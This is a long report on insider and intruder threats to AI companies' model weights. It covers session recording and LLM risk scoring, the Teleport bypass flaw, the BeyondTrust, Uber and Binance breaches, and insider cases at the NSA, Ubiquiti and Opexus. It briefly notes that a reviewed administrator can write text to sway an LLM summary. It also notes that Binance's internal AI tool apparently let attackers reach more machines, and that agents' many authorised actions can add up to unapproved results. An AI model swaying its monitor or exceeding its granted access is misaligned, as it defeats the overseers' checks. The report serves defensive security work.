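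Alerts direct reviewers to the sessions most likely to matter. A company could ask for a review whenever an administrator connects to an unfamiliar address from a GPU node, reads a checkpoint without an open repair ticket, or stops a recorder. Kernel records have a fixed structure, so they suit such rules better than terminal text. An alert may still come too late to protect the weights unless the system can also end the session or block the transfer.

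A colleague who reviews a session recording knows which commands make sense for a repair, but may also be a friend or accomplice of the administrator who was recorded. By default, Teleport's ordinary access role lets people view only their own sessions, while its auditor role lets them view everyone's. Arent describes an arrangement in which each team reviews its own sessions and a compliance group reviews everyone's access to production. The compliance group is the more useful check on a malicious administrator, provided it includes someone who understands the commands.

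Reviewers can also see everything in the recordings. In *Automate compliance session review with Teleport and Amazon Bedrock*, an undated article on an Amazon blog, Arent and Boreddy warn that the output may include credentials and internal system details. Teleport avoids recording hidden passwords, but if an administrator displays a configuration file that contains a password, the recording will include it. Someone who steals the archive could then find credentials that still work.

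Recordings can also expose personal data. Citrix's *Session Recording* describes a feature that uses AI to search recordings for API keys, source code and medical details such as patients' names and diagnoses. Such a scan can help a company decide which recordings to restrict. On an AI cluster, a recording of an administrator's screen could also include users' conversations with the model. The company should therefore limit who can open recordings, log each viewing, and delete recordings when it no longer needs them for investigations.

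### Language models as reviewers

In September 2025, Teleport added session summaries written by language models. Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries* explains that when a session ends, Teleport checks it against the customer's rules to decide whether to summarise it and which model to use. If the session qualifies, Teleport sends the recording to a provider such as OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock and stores the summary with the original. The feature is off until the customer enables it.

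In the version that Arent and Boreddy describe, the model also rates the session's risk as low, medium, high or critical, based on the commands, any signs of concealment and whether the activity looks unusual. The rating helps people decide what to review first, and a security team can set an alert for critical sessions. The summary arrives only after the session ends, so it can help an investigation but can't interrupt a theft in progress.

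Teleport's published performance figure measures speed, not accuracy. Teleport reported in its press release that early customers had cut their review time by more than 90%, but a model that missed every attack could save reviewers just as much time. Teleport's documentation says that accuracy may vary, and its terms for AI features tell customers to check the output's factual claims independently.

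A buyer would need to know what share of malicious sessions the model flags and what share of harmless ones. The second rate matters because harmless sessions are far more common. At a company with 2,000 sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give reviewers about 20 harmless sessions a day to examine, and they might soon stop looking carefully. The company could measure both rates on its own systems by having a security team stage thefts among ordinary sessions.

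Summaries have further limits. The model works from the recording, so anything missing from the terminal transcript may also be missing from the summary. Teleport's default maximum session length for summaries is 200 kilobytes, which a long repair can easily exceed. A company that treats unsummarised sessions as safe would overlook some of its longest ones. The person under review also writes part of the text the model is given, and may try to influence the summary.

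Privacy is another concern. Fudo Security's *AI Session Summary [BETA]* says Fudo's summaries require sending session data to an outside provider, while its separate behavioural analysis runs on an internal model. An AI company might hesitate to send recordings of its clusters to a provider that is also a competitor. With Teleport, it can instead connect a model it runs itself, as long as the people under review don't administer that model.

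Vendors have begun to apply the same idea to AI agents that do administrators' work. Compare the Cloud's *Teleport adds session summaries, classifiers and risk scoring to secure AI agents* reports that Teleport now offers summaries and risk scores for agents' sessions. Teleport argues that many individually authorised actions by a group of agents can add up to a result that nobody approved. Reviewing one session at a time could miss this, just as it could miss a person who spreads a theft over several weeks.

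### Teleport's authentication bypass

According to Fortinet, on 5 June 2025 Teleport discovered a flaw that let remote attackers bypass its SSH login checks. The flaw, CVE-2025-49825, affected all versions at the time. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49825* (2025) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, based on an attack that works over the network and requires no existing privileges or mistake by a user.

Picard (2026), in *How Two Small Bugs Led to a Critical Vulnerability*, explains what caused the vulnerability and calls it Teleport's first critical one in a decade. Teleport's code accepted certificates signed with an ordinary user's certificate instead of the CA's key, which the draft SSH certificate standard forbids. A Go library that Teleport used should have caught the error, but it had a related bug, and either bug alone would have been harmless.

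An attacker who could sign certificates had much the same power as one who had stolen the CA's private key. Short expiry times gave no protection, because the attacker could make a new certificate whenever the old one expired. A second factor at the normal login page didn't help either, because the attacker didn't need to use it. The flaw therefore threatened both the access control and the record of who had used it.

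Teleport released fixes for major versions 12 through 17. Arghire reported in *Critical Authentication Bypass Flaw Patched in Teleport* that Teleport had updated its cloud customers automatically, but that customers had to update the agents they ran themselves. The central gateway and the agent on each server both needed the fix because each had to reject the forged certificates. Teleport automatically locked some agents that still ran vulnerable versions. It also delayed the technical details and the open-source patch until 30 June to give customers time to install the fixed releases.

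Fortinet knew of no public exploit and no attacks when Arghire wrote in June 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-49825* (2025) lists a researcher's announcement on 31 October of a complete working exploit, followed by more public write-ups in February 2026. Companies that had not updated by then were in much greater danger because attackers no longer had to work out the method themselves.

Teleport responded by paying for a review of the Go library, which many other programs use. The security firm NCC Group carried out the review in early 2026 and made 15 findings, but considered the code generally well structured. Picard says the review led to nine new CVEs, the public identifiers for security flaws. Go's security announcement describes one of these flaws, which could make a server stop enforcing a certificate's restrictions after the user completed a second login step. A certificate meant to run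 a single command might then have allowed much more.

A gateway gives a company one place to set its access policy, remove former staff's access and collect session recordings. Without one, the company has to do this on every server and can miss some access, as large enterprises have with their many forgotten SSH keys. Even without a gateway, a serious bug in OpenSSH could expose every server that runs it. But a gateway adds more code that can fail, and its failure can expose the whole cluster at once. Attackers have broken in through other vendors' administration tools, including BeyondTrust's.

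For an AI company, the gateway is probably worth having if the servers don't rely on it completely. Firewalls can block SSH connections that don't come from the gateway, so a forged certificate is useless to someone who can't reach the gateway. The checkpoint store can require a credential from a different authority, so an intruder with root on an idle GPU node still can't fetch the weights. Neither measure protects the decrypted weights in the memory of a node running the model.

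## Break-ins through administrators' tools: BeyondTrust, Uber and Binance

Many companies control administrators' access with a privileged access management (PAM) system, which stores and issues their credentials and monitors their sessions. BeyondTrust sells PAM systems and also Remote Support, which lets help-desk staff view and control employees' computers over the internet. In December 2024, intruders used a stolen key for the cloud version of Remote Support to get into computers at the US Treasury.

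Outsiders also used internal tools to attack Uber in 2022 and Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in 2026. AI companies rely on the same kinds of tools, although none of these organisations was guarding model weights.

### One stolen key and 17 BeyondTrust customers

Each Remote Support customer has its own copy of the service, called an instance, and BeyondTrust hosts the cloud instances. The stolen credential was an API key, a secret string that a program presents in place of a password. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, describes it as an infrastructure key that the intruders used to reset passwords on customers' instances. The incident involved 17 customers.

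The Treasury Department told the Senate Banking Committee that the key let the intruders override the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and open unclassified documents. GovExec (2025), citing the Washington Post, reports that they also got into the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which imposes economic sanctions. According to Reuters' *US Treasury says Chinese hackers stole documents in 'major incident'* (2024), the Treasury attributed the break-in to Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

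BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on one customer's instance on 2 December, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 5 December it established that the intruders had reached several customers, revoked the key and suspended the affected instances. BeyondTrust told the Treasury about the break-in on 8 December. Because the key belonged to BeyondTrust, the Treasury depended on the company to notice the misuse and revoke the key. A Treasury spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that there was no evidence of continued access, and ABC News (2024) reported that the department had stopped using BeyondTrust.

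During its investigation, BeyondTrust also found and patched two flaws, CVE-2024-12356 and CVE-2024-12686. TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack* notes that they affected both Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access, another BeyondTrust product. BeyondTrust didn't describe either flaw as under attack in its advisories, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the more serious one, CVE-2024-12356, to its list of known exploited flaws. Customers who judged the urgency from the advisories alone could have patched too slowly.

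Limiting what the key could do looks more promising than shortening its life. If BeyondTrust had used a separate key for each customer, a stolen key would have exposed only that customer. A shorter-lived key would have done little if the intruders could return to wherever BeyondTrust kept it and take each replacement.

A just-in-time grant could have gone further by letting BeyondTrust reset a customer's passwords only while that customer had an open request for help. The stolen key would then have failed to reset passwords for any customer without an open request. A second approver on the customer's side could also have stopped the intruders by refusing a reset that nobody had asked for.

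Either rule would have to run in a system the key couldn't access. The intruders overrode the service's own security, and they might have overridden an approval rule inside the same service just as easily. On desktop computers, the employee at the keyboard can provide a simple independent check by accepting each remote session. Nobody sits at a GPU node, so an AI company that manages its servers with a similar tool would have to put the second check in a separate system.

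### Repeated login requests at Uber

Uber's intruder first got in through a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the intruder probably bought the contractor's company password on the dark web after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. Uber also required the contractor to approve a two-factor request for each login. The intruder kept trying to log in, sending a new request each time, until the contractor accepted one.

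From the contractor's account, the intruder got into several employees' accounts, which gave elevated permissions in tools including Slack and G Suite, Google's office software. Uber didn't explain how the intruder reached those other accounts, so it's hard to say which administrator's credential or tool was decisive.

The intruder downloaded some internal Slack messages and took or viewed data from a tool that the finance team used for invoices. The intruder also reached Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, where outside researchers report security bugs that, if unfixed, could help with further break-ins. Uber said it had already dealt with every report the intruder could have seen. It found no sign that the intruder had reached its databases of sensitive user information or the systems behind its apps, and it found no changes to its code. Uber published these interim findings four days after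 the incident became public.

Uber credited its security monitoring with spotting the problem quickly. But the intruder was unusually conspicuous, posting a message in a company-wide Slack channel and changing a network setting so that some internal websites showed employees a graphic image. An intruder quietly copying files would have left much less for the monitoring to detect.

Uber blocked the affected accounts or reset their passwords, replaced the keys to many internal services and froze changes to its code. It made employees log in again before they could use the restored tools, and promised stricter multifactor login. Uber believed the intruder belonged to Lapsus$, a group that had also breached Microsoft, Nvidia and the identity provider Okta that year.

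A hardware key that the contractor had to touch would probably have stopped the first step. Short-lived credentials wouldn't have, since the intruder obtained a new login rather than reusing an old one. Just-in-time grants could have helped at the next step, because the employees' accounts would have held no elevated permissions by default and the intruder would have had to request them and get approval.

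An intruder can wear down a second-person approver in the same way as the contractor. Suppose an approver has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting any given request, and each decision is independent. The chance of at least one mistake in n requests is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. An intruder who can send 50 requests has about a 64% chance of getting one through, while locking the account after three refusals cuts this to about 6%. Real approvers may become more careless or more suspicious as requests pile up, so the exact figures would differ. A refusal should still alert the security team and block further attempts, because otherwise the intruder can keep trying.

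### Five months inside Binance

The Binance theft came much closer to what an AI company has to fear, because the attackers ran their own code beside the company's most valuable secret. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the incident report Binance published on 3 November 2026. The report identifies three engineers by letter. A and C worked on the company's cryptocurrency wallets, and B was a software engineer looking for another job.

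| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A clicked on a search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs | Knowledge of A's role and A's colleagues |
| September | Engineer B ran a coding assignment from a fake employer on a work computer | Control of B's computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used an internal AI tool from B's computer | Control of A's and C's computers, and a deployment token stored on A's |
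| 29 October | From C's computer, they used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script | The ability to make unauthorised transfers |
| 29 October, from 20:05 UTC | They moved funds out of Binance's wallets | About $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency |

Binance detected the June infection. It replaced Engineer A's computer and changed all the related credentials, a step that short-lived credentials make automatic. This ended the attackers' access, but they kept what they had learned about the wallet team. Four months later, they targeted the same engineer in a different way.

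Binance's security software didn't detect the malware on Engineer B's computer. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version and contacted a server that the attackers controlled, according to The Register, quoted in *Binance Heist* (Tsai, 2026). Tyler Reguly, of the security company Fortra, told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of the developers' work. Developers constantly download and run other people's code, so malicious code doesn't stand out much.

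The attackers stole the funds through a signing service, the system that authorises transfers out of the wallets. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that they ran their script against this service. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need a copy of the keys, because they could get Binance's system to approve the transfers. Services that sign SSH certificates have the same weakness.

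Binance learned that something was wrong from an internal alert about large transfers, but by then the first funds were leaving. The attackers moved 233.46 million units of the currency XRP out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations during the theft.

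By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the assets, roughly 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. Tsai quotes an estimate by Molly White, a writer on cryptocurrency, that the attackers got away with between $2.4 billion and $3.4 billion. An AI company would have no similar way to recover stolen weights. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

### What the AI tool did, and what it didn't

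The step on 20 October is the least clear. Muncaster, Constantin and Reuters each describe the AI tool's role in about a sentence, and none explains what privileges it had or how it gave the attackers control of two more computers. Those details matter to any company that gives its staff similar tools.

One possibility is that the tool could run commands on engineers' computers with its own privileges. In that case it was effectively an administrator's tool, like Remote Support, and the attackers could use it to reach machines that Engineer B had no right to control. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with few rights gets it to use its greater rights on their behalf. The remedy would be to let the tool do only what the engineer it is acting for may do.

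Another explanation is that the tool had no special rights, but engineers A and C trusted what it delivered, such as code or instructions that the attackers had altered. In that case, narrower permissions would help less, and the company would need to check or isolate the tool's output before anyone ran it. Binance said it had rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the first explanation somewhat better, but a company might well rebuild both after any serious breach.

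Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Most security experts have asked what attackers can do with AI, but Segal thinks too few have asked what attackers can do with the AI tools their victims already run.

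The known steps support Segal's argument, since every technique on that list is older than today's language models. But the argument is about what the attackers needed, and they could still have used AI to write the malware or make the fake employer convincing. Constantin mentions other security experts' warnings that North Korean groups may be using AI in cryptocurrency thefts. Either way, the practical conclusion for an AI company is to list every machine its internal agents can change and protect those agents as carefully as it would a PAM system.

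To guard against fake interviews, Segal also advises engineers to run unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards, instead of on their work computer. Segal advises companies to promise not to punish anyone who reports running something suspicious while looking for another job, because otherwise an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a personal reason to keep quiet. Segal has no information that an engineer kept quiet at Binance, where several weeks passed between the interview and the attackers' next known move.

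### Which controls could have stopped the Binance theft

A Hacker News commenter quoted by Tsai considered the deployment token on Engineer A's computer a bigger failure than the interview. The commenter argued that a company of Binance's size should deploy software only through its automated build system, so that no engineer has to keep such a token on a laptop.

Nine days passed between the takeover of Engineer A's computer and the theft. If the attackers copied the token on the first day, even a credential with a one-week life would have expired two days before they used it. But they may still have controlled the computer on 29 October, in which case they could have waited for A to get a new one. Expiry would have been a much stronger defence if each new token had required A to touch a hardware key. The attackers would then have had to act while A was working, when someone was more likely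 to notice.

With just-in-time grants, A would have had permission to deploy containers only during approved work. The attackers could still have requested a grant in A's name, so the protection depends on how requests are approved. If the system approved any request from the right team, the attackers would have got through after a short delay, leaving an extra log entry. Requiring a matching change already under review would have made approval harder to get.

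Requiring approval from any second member of the team might not have stopped the attackers. Although they were using one engineer's credentials, they controlled the computers of two wallet engineers, so they might have requested a deployment as one and approved it as the other.

Companies can make this harder by choosing the approver at random. In a team of ten where attackers control two computers, a request from one has a one-in-nine chance of going to the other. The system has to keep the same approver if a request is cancelled and resubmitted, or the attackers could keep trying until they got the one they wanted. Requiring two approvals besides the requester's would have forced the attackers to compromise a third computer. An approver from a different team would also help, since the attackers had spent months studying this one.

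The approver also has to know what they are approving. Malware on their computer could show a routine update while sending approval for something else. A separate device that displays the request would defend against this if it showed enough to tell a normal container from a malicious one. For a software deployment, it would have to show a reviewed version of the code, because few people could judge a container from its name.

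These controls act before the attackers' code starts running, but a limit on transfers could have acted afterwards. The XRP left at an average of more than 58 million units a minute, and a cap enforced by a system that A's token couldn't change would have given Binance time to respond to its alert. RAND's proposed limit on data leaving a weight store is based on the same idea.

If the token really allowed one person to put new code next to the signing service, a malicious administrator in Engineer A's job could have stolen the money without a fake interview or an AI tool. Token expiry wouldn't have prevented this, since the administrator could have obtained a new token at any time. An independent approver and a transfer limit would have worked against such an administrator almost as well as against the attackers. According to Reuters' source, only a limited number of engineers had direct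 access to the wallets, which reduces the risk but doesn't limit what each of those engineers could do.

According to Muncaster, Binance responded by replacing devices and tokens, scanning employees' computers more, improving its detection of unusual behaviour and strengthening risk controls on the wallet service. Those risk controls could include a second approver or a transfer limit. Most of the other measures are aimed at outsiders.

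### One vault or many scattered keys

A PAM system attracts attackers because it controls access to so many machines. An intruder who takes it over gets everyone's access at once, rather than having to start with one stolen credential and search for more. The intruder may also be able to create new accounts and alter the record of who used them. Traffic from the PAM system also looks legitimate, since the system is meant to log in to sensitive machines.

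The BeyondTrust case is good evidence for this. One key exposed 17 organisations, including a government department that a foreign state had strong reasons to spy on. The Teleport flaw could have exposed far more companies if attackers had found it first. Lapsus$'s breach of Okta, which logs people in to other companies' systems, suggests that attackers also see the value of such targets.

Defenders of these products reply that administrators' credentials exist whether or not a company buys a vault for them, and that without one they end up unmonitored on laptops, in scripts and in forgotten files. Binance lost $6.3 billion partly because a powerful token was stored on an engineer's computer. Uber's intruder started with a password that had leaked from a contractor's personal device. Ylonen and colleagues warn that forgotten SSH keys can build up in large numbers.

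One advantage of scattering is that a single theft may expose only part of the system. This helps a company whose secrets are spread across many machines a lot more than it helps protect model weights, because a thief needs only one administrator's credential for the checkpoint store to steal the weights.

Suppose 50 administrators each keep a credential for the checkpoint store on their laptop, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing it to an outsider. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose the company moves the credentials into a PAM system that has a 5% chance a year of being breached. An outsider who controls an administrator's laptop may still be able to log in to the PAM system as its owner. If hardware keys and just-in-time grants cut that risk to 0.1% a year for each administrator, the yearly chance of at least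 one break-in by either route is 1 − 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁰, or about 10%.

On these invented figures the PAM system is clearly better, and would remain so until its annual risk of a breach rose above about 36%. Three incidents can't show what the real figures are, particularly since companies are more likely to disclose a spectacular break-in than a minor one. A state that wanted a particular company's weights might also put much more effort into attacking the PAM system than an ordinary criminal would, which would raise the 5%.

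By the same arithmetic, cutting the number of administrators who hold a credential from 50 to 10 would also reduce the annual risk to about 10%, even if the credentials stayed on laptops. This supports RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. A company can cut the number of holders and also take the credentials off laptops. It can also keep the checkpoint store's credentials out of the PAM system that its help desk and office staff use, so that a breach like the one at BeyondTrust doesn't expose those credentials.

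## Insiders with administrator access: the NSA, Ubiquiti and Opexus

Edward Snowden, Nickolas Sharp and Muneeb Akhter started with accounts their employers had given them, while the intruders at BeyondTrust, Uber and Binance needed a stolen credential or a hijacked computer to get in. Snowden copied secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2012 and 2013. Sharp stole data from the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti in 2020, and Akhter deleted government databases at the software contractor Opexus in 2025.

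The three cases differ in how much has been established in court. US prosecutors charged Snowden in 2013, but he had already left the country and has never stood trial. Sharp and Muneeb Akhter each pleaded guilty to some of the charges against them, and a jury convicted Akhter's twin brother, Sohaib. None of the employers was an AI developer, although prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in a separate case in 2026.

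### An administrator whose job was moving files

Snowden was a contractor at the NSA's site in Hawaii, where he ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. In *Clear and Present Danger*, a public interview from 2013, Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, said that Snowden's job was to move data and that, as a system administrator, he also had access to thumb drives. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in 2016 that a contractor in Hawaii had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, or roughly 5,000 a day.

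Most controls against outsiders would not have stopped Snowden. A hardware key, a five-minute certificate or a device check confirms that an authorized person is connecting, and he was authorized. A just-in-time grant would have required a reason, but he could truthfully have said that he needed to move files. The NSA lacked a rule requiring a second person's approval before an administrator copied files to a removable drive.

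That second person couldn't have read all 1.5 million documents, which at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. An approver in this position has to judge a transfer by its purpose, destination and size instead. This is easier for model weights than for documents, because few repairs require copying a checkpoint to a portable drive.

Many people defend Snowden's disclosures as whistleblowing. The disclosures revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised this. Alexander said they had done the country "significant and irreversible damage". In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) predicted that an agency with thousands of administrators would always have some whistleblowers among them.

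Access controls block administrators from copying files, whatever their motive. An AI company that tightens these controls should therefore also give administrators a way to report serious concerns without taking files, preferably to someone outside their own management.

### How much of the NSA's plan it carried out

Alexander's first remedy was to let fewer administrators write to removable media and to apply a two-person rule to those who still could. The NSA would also lock its server rooms so that entry required two people. Alexander admitted that the changes would make the work harder, since administrators need removable media to do their jobs.

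In August 2013 Alexander announced a much bigger change. The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators and planned to cut about 90% of them by automating their work, according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). Schneier doubted that any administrator believed this was possible, and he also doubted that the automation would improve security.

Cutting the number of administrators from 1,000 to 100 would leave fewer people who could do what Snowden did. But somebody still has to write and run the automation, and a malicious change to it could affect every machine it manages. The cut would help most if a second person had to review changes to the automation.

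The NSA grouped its reforms into 40 measures called Secure the Net and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The inspector general then examined seven that dealt with privileged access.

| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Levels of administrator access matched to the work | Done |
| A count of administrators, removing access from those who didn't need it | Done |
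| Two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| A second authentication stage for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done, and the number rose |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done, and the number rose |

The 90% figure doesn't appear in the audit. The auditors counted all privileged users, not just administrators, and the published version omits the totals. It therefore can't show exactly what happened to the original 1,000 administrators, but nothing in it suggests a reduction close to 90%.

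The NSA had trouble measuring any reduction in privileged users because it hadn't known how many it had. It had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked. The list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In the summer of 2013 the agency took privileged access away from some users and made them apply for it again. It reported the result as a reduction, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily.

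The two-person rule for server rooms was also hard to implement fully. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unlocked equipment. Two people may enter a room together and then work on different machines, so an unlocked rack still gives one of them a chance to act alone. Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general was still criticising the two-person controls. ClearanceJobs describes the same finding in the report for April to September 2021, eight years after Alexander promised the change.

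The NSA told the auditors that it had acted urgently after an unforeseen breach and considered its progress a good news story. It also argued, fairly, that no single measure can eliminate the threat from insiders. But the auditors had objected that the agency called measures complete when they were only partly in place. An AI company with a few data centres should find the rule easier to apply, especially before a theft. It also needs a separate rule for remote logins, since an administrator who works over the network doesn't have to enter the room.

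### Sharp joined the investigation of his own theft

Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which Pierson (2021) identified as the "Company-1" in court papers. He had access to credentials for the company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) and GitHub accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he used this access in December 2020 to download gigabytes of confidential data while interviewing for another job.

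Sharp changed Ubiquiti's log retention settings. He also renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible. In January 2021, while on the team repairing the damage, he posed as an outside attacker and sent the company a ransom note. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed backdoor. When Ubiquiti refused, he published some of the files.

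The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* says that Sharp used a commercial VPN service to hide his home internet address, but a brief outage at his home exposed the address during the downloads. FBI agents searched the house in March 2021. Days later, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and prompted news stories that blamed an unknown hacker with root access to Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. The company's share price fell by about 20% in two days, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

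Prosecutors charged Sharp with four offences. Lee's *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal* (2023) reports that they dropped the count of making an extortionate threat when he pleaded guilty to the other three: damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution. Sharp said the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill", but the judge rejected this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023).

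As the company's cloud administrator, Sharp would probably have passed any login check, and a short-lived credential would have renewed for him as it would have for his colleagues. Requiring a second person to approve bulk downloads could have stopped the theft. Logs he couldn't alter would have made it easier to investigate.

### Keeping logs away from the people they record

An administrator who controls the retention settings can have the system discard a log entry on schedule instead of deleting it by hand, so its removal looks like routine housekeeping. They may also be able to switch off logging for a service or change the name that appears beside an action.

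Like session recordings, these logs belong in storage that the administrators don't control. For a company that rents its servers, that means a separate cloud account run by the security team, with a retention period that nobody can shorten. The company should also require a second approver for any change to logging, and alert the security team when someone asks for one. Such changes are rare, so a second approval would take little of the administrators' time.

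The login system should supply the names in the log, rather than the requester, who supplies them in Netflix's sample program for SSH certificates. Sharp would have found it harder to cast suspicion on his coworkers if users couldn't edit those names.

Even a complete log shows only which account acted, not who was using it. If Ubiquiti had seen Sharp's credentials in its records, he could have claimed that the hacker described in the ransom note had stolen them. If every login requires an approved company laptop and a touch on a hardware key, a malicious administrator will find it much harder to blame a thief.

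Because Sharp was on the response team, he could watch the investigation and try to mislead the investigators. After a break-in that used administrator credentials, a company should first store a copy of the logs with people who don't have those credentials, such as an outside firm. This can slow the recovery, because the administrators under suspicion usually know the systems best. They can still make repairs while a colleague watches, as long as someone else controls the evidence.

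### One account left open at Opexus

Opexus supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted some of their data on its own servers. Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026) identifies Opexus as the Akhter brothers' employer, which court papers call Company-1, the label also used for Sharp's employer. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015 and gone to prison. When Opexus discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

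The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives an approximate time for each step that afternoon. These times are the prosecutors' allegations.

| Time | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails, but Muneeb gets in |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
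| 4:58 pm | Muneeb deletes a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs |
| 5:52 pm | The deletions end, with about 96 databases gone |
| 6:22 pm | Muneeb starts copying about 1,805 files from a company laptop to a USB drive |

On these figures, Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. Many held records of public requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and others held sensitive investigative files. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost every FOIA request from 14 to 18 February, which suggests that their newest usable backup was about four days old.

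Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. The court first set Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. By July the department's case page listed a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 as the next date, with no indication of which brother it was for.

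The obvious missing control was immediate revocation of both brothers' access. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that US employers often disable employees' accounts before telling them they have lost their jobs. Opexus did this, or nearly did, for Sohaib, but it is unclear why Muneeb's account stayed open.

Disabling one account isn't enough to revoke an administrator's access. The administrator may also have SSH keys, API tokens and passwords for shared accounts, and may already be logged in when the dismissal meeting starts. Muneeb allegedly told his brother that he was "still connected", so he may have been using an earlier session. SSH sessions can outlast the certificates that opened them, so the company has to end those sessions too. A 24-hour certificate issued at nine that morning would have stayed valid until nine the next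 day.

Other controls could have protected the databases even if someone forgot to revoke an account. With just-in-time grants, Muneeb could have deleted data only during an approved task. If deleting a production database had required a second person's approval, he could not have deleted even the first one. Revocation depends on people getting every step right on a difficult day, so an AI company should want at least one of these controls for its checkpoints.

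Revoking the brothers' access would not have stopped them from taking passwords while they still worked there. On 1 February, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, and gave it to Muneeb. Someone then used it to access that person's email. Prosecutors also alleged that Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and used them to enter hundreds of email accounts.

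Sohaib could query the database legitimately, so a login control wouldn't have stopped him. The company could have stored the passwords only as hashes, scrambled values that a server can check logins against but staff can't easily reverse. It could also have asked why an employee was looking up one complainant.

The attempt to erase the logs didn't prevent the prosecution. The indictment quotes the brothers talking about a possible police raid during the deletions, and Ars Technica reports that they had forgotten to stop recording their Teams meeting. Investigators were lucky here, as they were with the outage at Sharp's home, and a company that relies on such luck will fail to catch more careful administrators.

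### Sabotage takes minutes, while theft needs a way out

A command to delete a database is a few words long, and the damage starts as soon as the server accepts it. Even if Opexus had noticed the first deletion and cut Muneeb off ten minutes later, it would have lost about 17 databases at his average rate. Monitoring alone is therefore a weak defence against sabotage, and the company has to prevent the command or be able to undo it.

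Backups can undo most deletions if the administrator can't delete the backups too. An AI company could keep recent checkpoints in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period, even by the people who run it. It could also delay the deletion of any checkpoint for a day and notify several people. Both measures use more storage, a real cost when a cluster saves hundreds of terabytes of checkpoints, but the company could protect only some of them.

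Deletion is easy to notice, but an administrator who quietly altered a model's weights or training code could do damage that went unnoticed for much longer. Meta's engineers sometimes needed days to trace numerical errors caused by faulty hardware, and a deliberate change could be harder to find. Backups help only if the company discovers the change before it discards the last good copy. The company could detect tampering with a stored checkpoint by comparing it with a digital fingerprint recorded when the training job saved it, as long as the administrator couldn't alter the fingerprint.

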